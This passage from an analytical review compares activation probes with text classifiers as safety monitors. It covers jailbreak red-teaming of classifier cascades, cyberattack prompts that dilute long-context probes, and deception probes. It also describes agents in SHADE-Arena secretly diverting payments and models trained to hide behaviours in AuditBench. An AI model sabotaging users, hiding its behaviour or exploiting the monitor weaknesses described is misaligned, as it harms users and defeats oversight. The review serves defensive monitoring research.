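| Cascade, same threshold | 53 | 40 |
| Cascade, lower threshold for the large classifier | 42 | 100 |

In the second row, the first stage has cleared 60 of the large classifier's false positives, along with three harmful prompts that the classifier would have flagged. The developer can then lower the large classifier's threshold until there are 100 false positives again, which lets it catch 11 more harmful prompts. The first stage only has to score those 11 above its own threshold, which the developer sets low so that it clears few harmful prompts. At the higher threshold it would need as a standalone detector, the first stage might have missed all 11.

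Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the same explanation, that the first stage removes many more false positives than correct catches. Their result is therefore evidence that the stages wrongly flag different harmless prompts, but weak evidence about whether they miss the same harmful ones. The harmless test data also included OR-Bench, a collection with many harmless prompts that look dangerous, so there were more false positives to remove than in ordinary traffic. They give one explanation for all the first stages they tested, which included small text classifiers and the partly retrained model, so the result is not specific to probes.

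They also warn that the improvement may disappear if someone deliberately attacks the cascade. If an attacker can reliably get a low score from the first stage, their requests never reach the large classifier.

### Test attacks selected by an output classifier

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, which the researchers rewrote in various ways, including some ways that were absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from red-teaming, in which people attacked Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers to find their weaknesses. Each of these prompts had drawn a response that an output classifier judged harmful.

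This part of the test excluded any prompt whose harmful response the output classifier missed. Suppose 2,700 attacks drew harmful responses, and the output classifier flagged 2,500 and missed 200. Suppose also that a probe misses 100 of the 2,500 and 80 of the 200.

| | All 2,700 attacks | The 2,500 selected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the probe | 180 (6.7%) | 100 (4%) |
| Missed by the output classifier | 200 (7.4%) | 0 |
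| Missed by both | 80 (3%) | 0 |

The full set has an overlap ratio of 6. In the selected set, the probe looks better than it is, and the probe and the output classifier never miss the same case. The 2,500 red-team prompts therefore can't show whether a probe catches what that classifier misses.

Shared weaknesses are plausible because the new detectors were trained on an early version of the data used for the first Constitutional Classifiers. A type of attack that this data covered poorly could have fooled the output classifier during red-teaming and later the probe. How the prompts were selected matters less when comparing the probes with the small text classifiers, since all of them were tested on the same prompts.

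The red-teamers also didn't know about the probes and classifiers in the study. They were attacking Claude 3.5 models, while the detectors were built on Claude 3 Sonnet models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Training a probe on whole exchanges

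Cunningham, Wei and colleagues came closer to the comparison that matters for defense in depth. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with exchange classifiers, using whole exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The training data has one label per exchange, but the probe must score every token so that the system can stop a response midway. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, so ordinary training would push the probe to score that text as harmful too.

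They changed the training in two ways. The first was to smooth the probe's totals (the weighted sums before the sigmoid) by averaging them over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't decide the result. The second was to give each position a weight in the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the smoothed total at position t, the sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ is a constant set to 1. Positions where the probe most strongly indicates harm get nearly all the weight.

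In an invented exchange with three positions and smoothed totals of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label.

| True label of the exchange | Average loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

The probe receives almost no penalty for treating the first two positions as harmless if the exchange is harmful, but a large penalty for its one confident mistake if the exchange is harmless. This suits a system in which a single flag blocks the rest of the response.

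Using both changes worked better than using either alone, and reading all layers worked better than reading every second or every fourth. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of new research, reports that dropping either change led to roughly three times as many successful attacks. The cases a probe misses therefore depend heavily on how its developers train it, so an overlap measured for one probe may not hold for another on the same model.

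The probe was trained on a text classifier's graded scores. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well, but two probes with the same miss rate can miss different cases, so the choice of labels could still affect how much the probe's misses overlap with an output classifier's.

### Results on 7,000 red-team exchanges

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe with two exchange classifiers they had fine-tuned, a "small" one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one from an internal model about a third of that size. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about weapons. The researchers excluded every red-teamer whose exchanges had ever been used to train classifiers. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

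Attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time, or about 98 times in 7,000 exchanges. The probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one.

An attack succeeds only if the response is harmful and the detector doesn't flag it, so the success rate may not be the probe's miss rate. The paper doesn't report how many of the 7,000 responses were harmful. If only half were, the 98 successes would be 2.8% of the harmful cases. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point in the response, even if some harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may make the success rate look too low.

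It would also help to know which safeguards were active when the red-teamers produced these exchanges. If a text classifier was blocking responses at the time, the responses that got past it would be unusually hard for the new text classifiers, which were trained in a similar way. The probe would then look better by comparison.

The researchers next combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their totals and resetting the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate of any system in this comparison, substantially lower than either one alone. Adding the extra-small classifier to the small one helped only modestly. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without printing the values.

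This is the best evidence in the three studies that a probe adds protection. Each ensemble had the same refusal rate on WildChat as the single detectors, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more of those conversations. Comparing the probe with a second text classifier is also the right test, because almost any reasonable second detector could help a little. The probe helped more than the extra-small classifier did and used far less computation.

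The researchers chose each ensemble's weights on the test exchanges, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably doesn't explain the probe's advantage, because they tuned the pair of text classifiers the same way, and equal weights worked nearly as well as tuned ones when combining the probe with the small classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though the paper doesn't report how many more. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, so two detectors can have the same 0.1% refusal rate on it while one flags many more harmless chemistry questions. Part of the probe's contribution to the ensemble could come from a greater tendency to flag technical chemistry and biology, harmful or not. Repeating the comparison with thresholds set on harmless scientific questions would show how much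 of the improvement remains.

The ensemble's success rate also isn't a joint miss rate, because the ensemble can miss more or fewer cases than the two detectors miss in common. Suppose each detector alone flags scores above 3, and the ensemble flags average scores above 2.5. If both detectors give a harmful exchange 2.8, both miss it, but the ensemble catches it. If they give another harmful exchange 3.5 and 1, one detector catches it, but the ensemble misses it because the average is 2.25.

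The separate success rates don't determine how much the misses overlap either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues already have both detectors' scores for every exchange, so they could publish the two-by-two table of catches and misses without a new experiment.

They also tested a cascade in which the small classifier received only exchanges with a high enough probe score, and the two scores were averaged to make the final decision on those exchanges. The cascade had a lower attack success rate than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. It would have done worse if the probe had given very low scores to many of the attacks that the small classifier catches, because those attacks would never have reached the classifier. So at a lenient threshold, the probe misses few of the attacks that the small classifier would catch. It may still miss many of them at the strict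 threshold it needs when it works alone.

### What the lower score correlation shows

To explain why the probe helped more than a second text classifier, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the red-team exchanges. The Spearman rank correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. They concluded that the probe appears to use signals that complement the text classifiers' signals.

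The caption of the chart goes further by describing the errors as more independent. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* restates this claim, calling the errors "somewhat uncorrelated". But the researchers correlated scores, not errors, and the detectors caught nearly all of these attacks. If the probe missed 1.4% of the exchanges, only about 2.8% of all pairs of exchanges include one it missed. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on how the detectors rank attacks they catch.

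The result has some value. All the exchanges were attack attempts, so an easy contrast between attacks and everyday conversations can't have inflated the correlations. The probe was about as accurate as the small classifier, so its lower correlation isn't simply due to worse detection. It also ranked attacks differently even though it was trained on a text classifier's scores.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The two text classifiers share a developer, training data and general design, so the probe could easily look different by comparison. The probe is also built on a different model from the small classifier, learned from graded labels, and is a weighted sum instead of a fine-tuned language model. Any of these differences could lower the correlation, even if the guarded model's activations contain nothing that a text classifier couldn't work out from the text.

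Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report how the probe compares with the text classifier that labeled its training data. This comparison would help separate the effect of the choice of model from the effect of access to activations, because the classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations the probe reads. If the two rank attacks similarly, the choice of model probably matters more.

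Research outside jailbreaks gives some reason to suspect that the choice of model matters more. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in retrieved data, changed the model's answer. The monitors were small trainable additions to the model, which can use much more of its internal state than a linear probe can. Some used the computations that had produced the answer, and others used those of the same model rereading an altered version of the conversation.

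For a 14-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3, monitors that used the model's original computations reached an AUROC of 0.96. They reached 0.95 when the model reread the same text put into a single message, and 0.88 when it reread a paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks Oldfield and colleagues tested, using the original computations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. In these tests, a developer could therefore have recovered most of the monitor's performance by running the same model over the transcript afterwards.

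If jailbreaks are similar, a text classifier fine-tuned from the guarded model might catch most of what a probe catches, though it would take much more compute. But they may not be similar, because the original computations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior, and whether a jailbreak works can also depend on its exact wording.

### Red-teaming the complete systems

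Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also offered red-teamers rewards of up to $35,000 for breaking four complete systems. The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

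| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, followed by an ensemble of the probe and an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

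Only the last system uses a probe. Its rate is 42% lower than that of the cascade without one, but this rests on a single vulnerability. To check whether the difference could be luck, assume that the two systems are equally vulnerable. The probe system received 198,000 of the 767,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 25.8%. Each of the six vulnerabilities then had a 25.8% chance of turning up in the probe system, and the chance that at most one did is

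0.742⁶ + 6 × 0.258 × 0.742⁵ ≈ 0.51

If the two systems had the same true rate, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the probe system about half the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the probe system's rate to the cascade's runs from 0.01 to 5.

The campaign was too small to show a difference of this kind. Even if the red-teamers had found no vulnerabilities in the probe system, the same test would have given a probability of 0.22. They would have needed about 467,000 queries without finding a vulnerability to bring it down to 0.05. The calculation also assumes that vulnerabilities turn up at a steady rate per query, but a few skilled people probably find most of them, which makes the comparison even less certain.

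The table gives somewhat stronger evidence for showing a classifier the whole exchange than for adding a probe. The three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system with separate input and output classifiers. The same one-sided test gives a probability of about 0.045. However, the researchers didn't plan this grouping, and they changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns.

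The last two systems also differed in ways other than the probe. The guarded model changed from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an earlier pair of systems, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for a system with a probe, since the probe gets its input from the guarded model. The probe system also refused 0.050% of production traffic, about 39% more than the cascade's 0.036%, and a stricter threshold can stop more attacks even without a new kind of detector. The rules of the two campaigns, however, were largely the same.

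The counts also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the reward program found a strategy that made the cascade without a probe answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The probe system has had less red-teaming in the reward program than any of the other three systems. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the cascade without a probe as their production system and the probes as an exploration.

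Red-teaming could provide direct evidence about attacks that both detectors miss if the researchers published each detector's score for every successful attack. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade are especially useful because they got past a system made only of text classifiers. Running the probe on those transcripts would show how many it catches, but five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the probe caught all five, the 95% interval for its catch rate on such attacks would run from 48% to 100%.

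## What was measured on cyberattack requests and high-stakes conversations

Two other studies compared probes with text classifiers on the same cases. Kramár and colleagues looked for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Both found that combining a probe with a text classifier usually worked better than using either alone. Neither paper reports how often both methods missed the same case, but their separate miss rates limit how high or low that rate could be.

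### Google's tests on cyberattack prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They also used three Gemini models as text classifiers, giving them instructions for judging prompts. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself ("Flash" from here on) had the lowest overall error. The probes and this classifier therefore share an underlying model, unlike the probe and the small classifier in Anthropic's comparison.

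The training set had about 3,200 examples, mostly short attack prompts and ordinary harmless ones, with only 41 multi-turn attacks. The test covered five types of attack:

- short attack prompts that security experts had collected
- long prompts of up to about a million tokens, with an attack request placed before, after or among large amounts of code
- multi-turn conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious
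- existing jailbreaks, made by applying publicly known methods to the short attack prompts
- automated red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack request as part of a story

The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for each miss rate, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. Wrongly flagging one more percent of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing ten more percent of one type of attack. The researchers used the same weights to rank detectors on the test data, so a lower "test error" may reflect fewer false positives rather than fewer misses.

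### Why long prompts defeat some probes

Several of the probes were attention probes, which calculate two numbers for each token. The value v indicates harm, and the attention score s determines how much the token counts:

total = Σ exp(s_j) v_j / Σ exp(s_j)

Attention weights don't prevent the dilution that affects simple averaging. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains one revealing token with an attention score of 8 and a value of 5, while every other token has a score of 0 and a value of −1. The revealing token gets 75% of the weight, and the weighted sum of the values is 3.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same token gets 0.3% of the weight, and the sum is −0.98.

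The test showed roughly this pattern. A standard attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks, and a linear probe that averaged all tokens missed 99.13%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments applies the formula to every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, the revealing token gets 99.7% of the weight in its ten-token window, however long the prompt is. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks.

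Taking the highest score raises the risk of false positives, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce one high score. A related probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe. Training a standard attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

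### Misses by type of attack

The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them. The lowest possible joint miss rate is zero in every row.

| Type of attack | Selected probe misses | Flash misses | Highest possible joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 2.41% | 0.2% |
| Long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 3.03% | 0.2% |
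| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% | 13.51% | 3.5% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% | 20.65% | 8.8% |

The probe did better on existing jailbreaks, and Flash did better on multi-turn attacks and automated red teaming. This suggests that they complement each other, but the share of prompts that both miss depends on which prompts each one misses. Of the 431 prompts from automated red teaming, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. If all 89 are among the 183, adding the probe to Flash catches nothing new. If the misses are independent, about 38 prompts get past both.

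Where the miss rates differ, adding the better detector to the worse one must catch some additional cases. Flash must have caught at least 94 of the 183 red-teaming prompts that the probe missed, and the probe must have caught at least 72% of the jailbreaks that Flash missed. On short prompts the two miss rates are equal, so each detector might have caught all of the other's misses or none of them.

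The test data make these comparisons less certain. The jailbreak set has 17,108 prompts, but these are variations on at most 918 requests, so a few jailbreak methods could account for most of Flash's misses. For the automated red-teaming set, the researchers tuned the rewriting instructions to produce more attacks that got past a monitor. If that monitor was a probe, the set exaggerates the probe's weakness relative to Flash.

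The probe's advantage on jailbreaks also depends on its threshold. At the settings in the table, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and Flash about 0.25%. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on misses from 5 to 1, which favors thresholds that flag fewer prompts. The same probe design then flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts, close to Flash's rate. It missed 7.67% of the jailbreaks, nearly as many as Flash. It also missed 39.38% of the multi-turn attacks and 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts. The minimum share of Flash's jailbreak misses that the probe must have caught fell from 72% to 12%. The probe still had one clear advantage at this setting, flagging 2.01% of short harmless security questions compared with 14.09% for Flash.

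Not all probes have a low miss rate on jailbreaks, and two probes on the same model can differ more in miss rate than a probe and a text classifier do. One of the other probe designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the versions that score best. An early version missed 42.28% of the existing jailbreaks, compared with 2.41% for the selected probe and 8.74% for Flash.

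The selected probe and Flash also have their two highest miss rates on the same types of attack, automated red teaming and multi-turn conversations. When a test set mixes types, this alone makes them share more misses than chance would predict. If the five types are equally common and misses are independent within each type, the probe misses 16.5% of all attacks, Flash misses 11.5%, and both miss 2.7%. If misses were independent across the whole test set, both would miss 1.9%, so the overlap ratio is 1.4. The ratio will be higher if the two detectors also tend to miss the same prompts within each type.

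### The two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears prompts below the lower threshold and flags prompts above the upper one, and Flash classifies the rest. Unlike the first stage of Anthropic's early cascade, which could only clear prompts, this probe can also flag an attack that Flash would miss. The invented example below uses thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9.

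| Harmful prompt | Probe score | Flash's verdict if asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmless | the probe flags it |
| B | 0.60 | harmful | Flash flags it |
| C | 0.40 | harmless | missed |
| D | 0.10 | harmful | missed |

The cascade catches A, which Flash would miss, but misses D, which Flash would catch. If the probe's standalone threshold is 0.5, both detectors miss C, and so does the cascade. Whenever the standalone threshold lies between the cascade's two thresholds, the cascade misses every case that both detectors miss, so its miss rate is an upper limit on the joint miss rate. Publishing the cascade's miss rate for each type of attack would narrow the ranges in the earlier table.

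The study reports only a weighted test error for the cascade. Flash alone had a test error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. The best cascade had a lower error than either while sending only some prompts to Flash (about 8% according to the main text, about 3% according to an appendix). Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of about 2.59%, so the improvement comes from how the cascade selects which prompts to send.

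The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap. The error bars may also describe the cascade poorly, since the researchers calculated them by treating its error as a weighted average of the two detectors' errors. A weighted average can't be lower than both of its inputs, but the cascade is supposed to have a lower error than either detector. The researchers also chose the best operating points using the test data. They argue that this is acceptable because they varied only one parameter, but it makes the best point look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

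It is also unclear whether the cascade misses fewer attacks. According to the paper's introduction, the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the cited chart shows weighted test error. That error gives ordinary false positives a weight of 50, so a cascade could have a lower error than Flash while missing more attacks.

Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the test error. This is the study's best evidence that the two detectors make different mistakes, because the error could rise only if Flash misjudged some prompts that the probe had judged correctly. Those mistakes could be misses, false positives or both.

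The researchers had the data to determine whether the probe and Flash miss the same cases, because their method for choosing thresholds scores and compares the two verdicts on every prompt. But in the appendix that describes the method, they note only that the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. They don't report how often this happens or on which kind of prompt.

These figures also all come from fixed sets of attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense. They gave an automated attacker feedback over several attempts, but it did no better than repeating its first attempt the same number of times. A skilled person would probably make better use of the feedback, so the miss rates for determined attackers may be higher than those measured with automated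 red teaming.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues studied conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, which are often legitimate. A miss in this study is a high-stakes conversation that a detector fails to flag, regardless of anyone's intentions.

To make the training data, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write messages that people might send in them. They removed ambiguous examples and those that relied too heavily on telltale words such as "minor", which left about 8,000 examples. The six test collections came from other sources and included medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations with assistants that use software tools.

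GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations. Human reviewers agreed with about 87% of its labels in a small sample, so some conversations that both methods appear to miss may be mislabeled.

The main probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, reached an average AUROC of about 0.92 across the six collections, similar to medium-sized text classifiers, both prompted and fine-tuned. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to classify the conversations worked better, with an AUROC of 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. The probe did better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B once the researchers added training examples from the same sources as the test collections.

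At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier caught 55%, so they missed 57% and 45%. The share that both missed could be anywhere from 2% to 45%, and would be about 26% if their misses were independent.

On Aya Redteaming, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, the probe clearly outperformed every text classifier except the one that used the same Llama-3.3-70B model as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the line between high and low stakes is especially unclear in this collection, and that its position may vary between models. The result fits Oldfield and colleagues' finding that rerunning the same model over a transcript recovered most of a monitor's performance. A probe may therefore add less to a text classifier that uses the guarded model than to one that uses a different model.

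### What combining the detectors gained

McKenzie and colleagues combined the probe with each text classifier. They sent the classifier the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain, and averaged the two scores. The other conversations kept their probe scores. They varied the share sent to the classifier from 10% to 100%, where 100% is a full ensemble.

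For many pairs, the combination had a higher AUROC than either detector alone, even when the probe was paired with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model that performed worse than the probe. The researchers conclude from this improvement that the two methods make different types of errors, but they did not compare the errors case by case. In an appendix, they write that combining scores should help if the errors are "sufficiently uncorrelated", but they do not measure the correlation there.

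Averaging the two detectors' scores can raise AUROC above the probe's even when both detectors miss the same conversation. Suppose the probe and the text classifier both give a high-stakes conversation a score of 0.45, so both miss it at a threshold of 0.5. The probe gives a low-stakes conversation 0.60, wrongly ranking it above the high-stakes one, while the text classifier gives it 0.10. The averages are 0.45 for the high-stakes conversation and 0.35 for the low-stakes one, so AUROC rises, but only because averaging corrects the probe's false positive.

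Averaging two scores can also help by canceling out random variation in them. Unlike Anthropic's study of weapons requests, this study did not test whether a second text classifier would have helped as much as the probe.

Two combinations did not improve on the better detector. Adding the probe to prompted Llama-3.3-70B did not raise its best AUROC, although it gave similar results with much less computation. Adding a prompted version of Gemma-3-1B made the probe much worse. Equal weighting could explain both results, since a weak detector can make a simple average worse than the strong detector alone. The probe might still catch some conversations that prompted Llama-3.3-70B misses, but this test could not show that.

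The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for the probe's weaknesses. Some fooled it by using ethical language, such as a request promoting "responsible money laundering". Others put a harmful request after a harmless one, such as planning a three-day trip to Barcelona. The paper gives only the probe's results on these prompts. Running the text classifiers on them would be a quick way to look for shared weaknesses.

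### Later tests in 2026

A partial replication got much weaker results from high-stakes probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on data from the original study, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On one of the original test collections, the probes' AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.77, compared with about 0.95 for the original probe. They think the smaller model is the most likely reason. But McKenzie and colleagues had also trained a probe on this model, and its average AUROC across all six collections was 0.887, only slightly below the larger model's. Other differences probably contributed. For example, Bajwa and Poesio used 3,000 training examples instead of about 8,000. They did not test a text classifier, so their results don't show whether probes and classifiers miss the same cases.

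Which kind of detector works better also seems to depend on the subject. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, developed a probe that needs support from several parts of a conversation before it gives a high score. They compared it with a fine-tuned text classifier, using a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates. These were the results for Llama 3.1:

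| Test data | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations from the original study | 66.50% | 74.00% |
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemical weapons | 76.33% | 66.39% |

He and colleagues also tested the rolling-window design from Google's study. Although this design handled million-token prompts best, it did worse on chemical weapons than their own probe on all three models they tried.

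Google's selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. The newer *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding a classification instruction to the end of a prompt consistently improves probes on benchmarks absent from their training data. However, those benchmarks consist of chat-style prompts, and the study did not test whether the instruction also helps on multi-turn conversations or records of an AI agent using tools.

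## What was measured on deception and sabotage

Lies can be harder for a text classifier to judge than harmful requests. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever writes them, but a false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct information. The model's activations may show that it does, even when nothing in the conversation does. Deception is therefore where probes have the best chance of catching cases that no text classifier can. But researchers struggle to establish which statements are lies, so some apparent misses may be labeling errors.

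### Early probes and a direct test of what they add

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, had Llama-3.3-70B state simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the honest responses from the deceptive ones. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. As a baseline, they also had a language model judge the responses from the text. The results show only that the probe and the language model both missed the same response in at most 5% of deceptive cases, because the probe alone missed 1% to 5%.

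Even that limit depends on the probe's threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released did not match the method they described. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set it from whole-response scores instead, the share of deceptive roleplaying responses that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%, which raised the highest possible joint miss rate on that data from 4% to 26.8%.

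Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested more directly whether a probe adds anything. They had a language model judge transcripts for deception, then gave it the same transcripts with the probe's score for each token. Nothing else changed, so a consistent improvement has to come from the probe scores. Parrack et al. describe the improvements from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

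Giving the judge the probe scores is a better test of added information than averaging two detectors' scores, which can help just by canceling random variation. But it measures only the net change in missed cases. Suppose the judge misses 30 of 100 lies on its own and 24 with the probe scores. It may have caught six more lies, or caught ten more and missed four it had caught before. A small improvement could also mean that the judge used the scores badly.

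That last problem was clear in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which ran a similar test with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, and not to confess to it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With an ordinary chat interface, it was right in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added one tool at a time, including five that used the model's internals.

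The five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models. They made little difference on another group, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The best text-based tool reached 58.0% across all the models. None of the internal tools was a probe trained to score responses for deception, so these results are only indirect evidence about probes.

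Results on individual cases are also mixed. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features raised this to 8 of 16. But two text-based tools raised it to 15 of 16, so the agent could find the same behavior without looking inside the model. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the activation tool showed features about competitive programming, which the agent failed to interpret.

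### Training probes for sabotage by AI agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with text classifiers on AI agents that secretly worked against their users. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "Yes" or "No" that may be true or false. Because honest and dishonest answers can use the same word, the probe has to relate the answer to what came before.

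*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives some reason to want such varied training data. It compared 2,000 deception probes and found that choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, although this meant choosing after seeing the results. Two detectors might therefore share few misses on one type of deception and many on another.

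Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe. The table shows the share of sabotage steps each kind caught at a 1% false-positive rate when the agent was Kimi K3 or Nemotron-3 Ultra, two large open-weight models.

| Probe | What it does | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Averages six weighted sums, one per layer | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 30.5% | 39.2% |
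| EFC | Measures how activations vary together across tokens | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | Uses a small transformer to relate tokens and layers | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The linear probe was the worst of the four on one agent and the best on the other. A joint miss rate measured with one probe design may be badly wrong for another, as with Google's probes for cyberattack prompts.

The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent performs an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also has secret instructions to do something harmful. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends for a trip to Cabo. The agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to someone else's account and labels it "resort fees".

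After every step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The text monitors were text classifiers that read the user's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results of earlier steps, but not the agent's reasoning or its secret instructions.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, another open-weight model, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 text monitor did across SHADE-Arena and a second benchmark, BashArena, in which agents administer computer systems.

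### How much the probe must have added

On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73.0% of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, which implies that the Kimi K3 monitor caught between 45% and 48%. The table shows three ways 100 sabotage steps could divide between the two detectors if the monitor caught 46%.

| | Greatest overlap in misses | Independent misses | Least overlap in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
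| Only the probe catches it | 27 | 39 | 54 |
| Only the monitor catches it | 0 | 12 | 27 |
| Both catch it | 46 | 34 | 19 |
| Both miss it | 27 | 15 | 0 |

In every column, the probe catches at least 27 steps that the monitor misses. The gap between the two success rates is therefore the least that the probe adds to the monitor. The gap doesn't show how much the monitor adds to the probe, because the monitor could catch none of the steps that the probe misses or all of them.

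Hollinsworth and colleagues report each detector's success rate but not how many steps both detectors missed. They have released the training transcripts and the probes, but counting those steps requires both detectors' scores on each test step.

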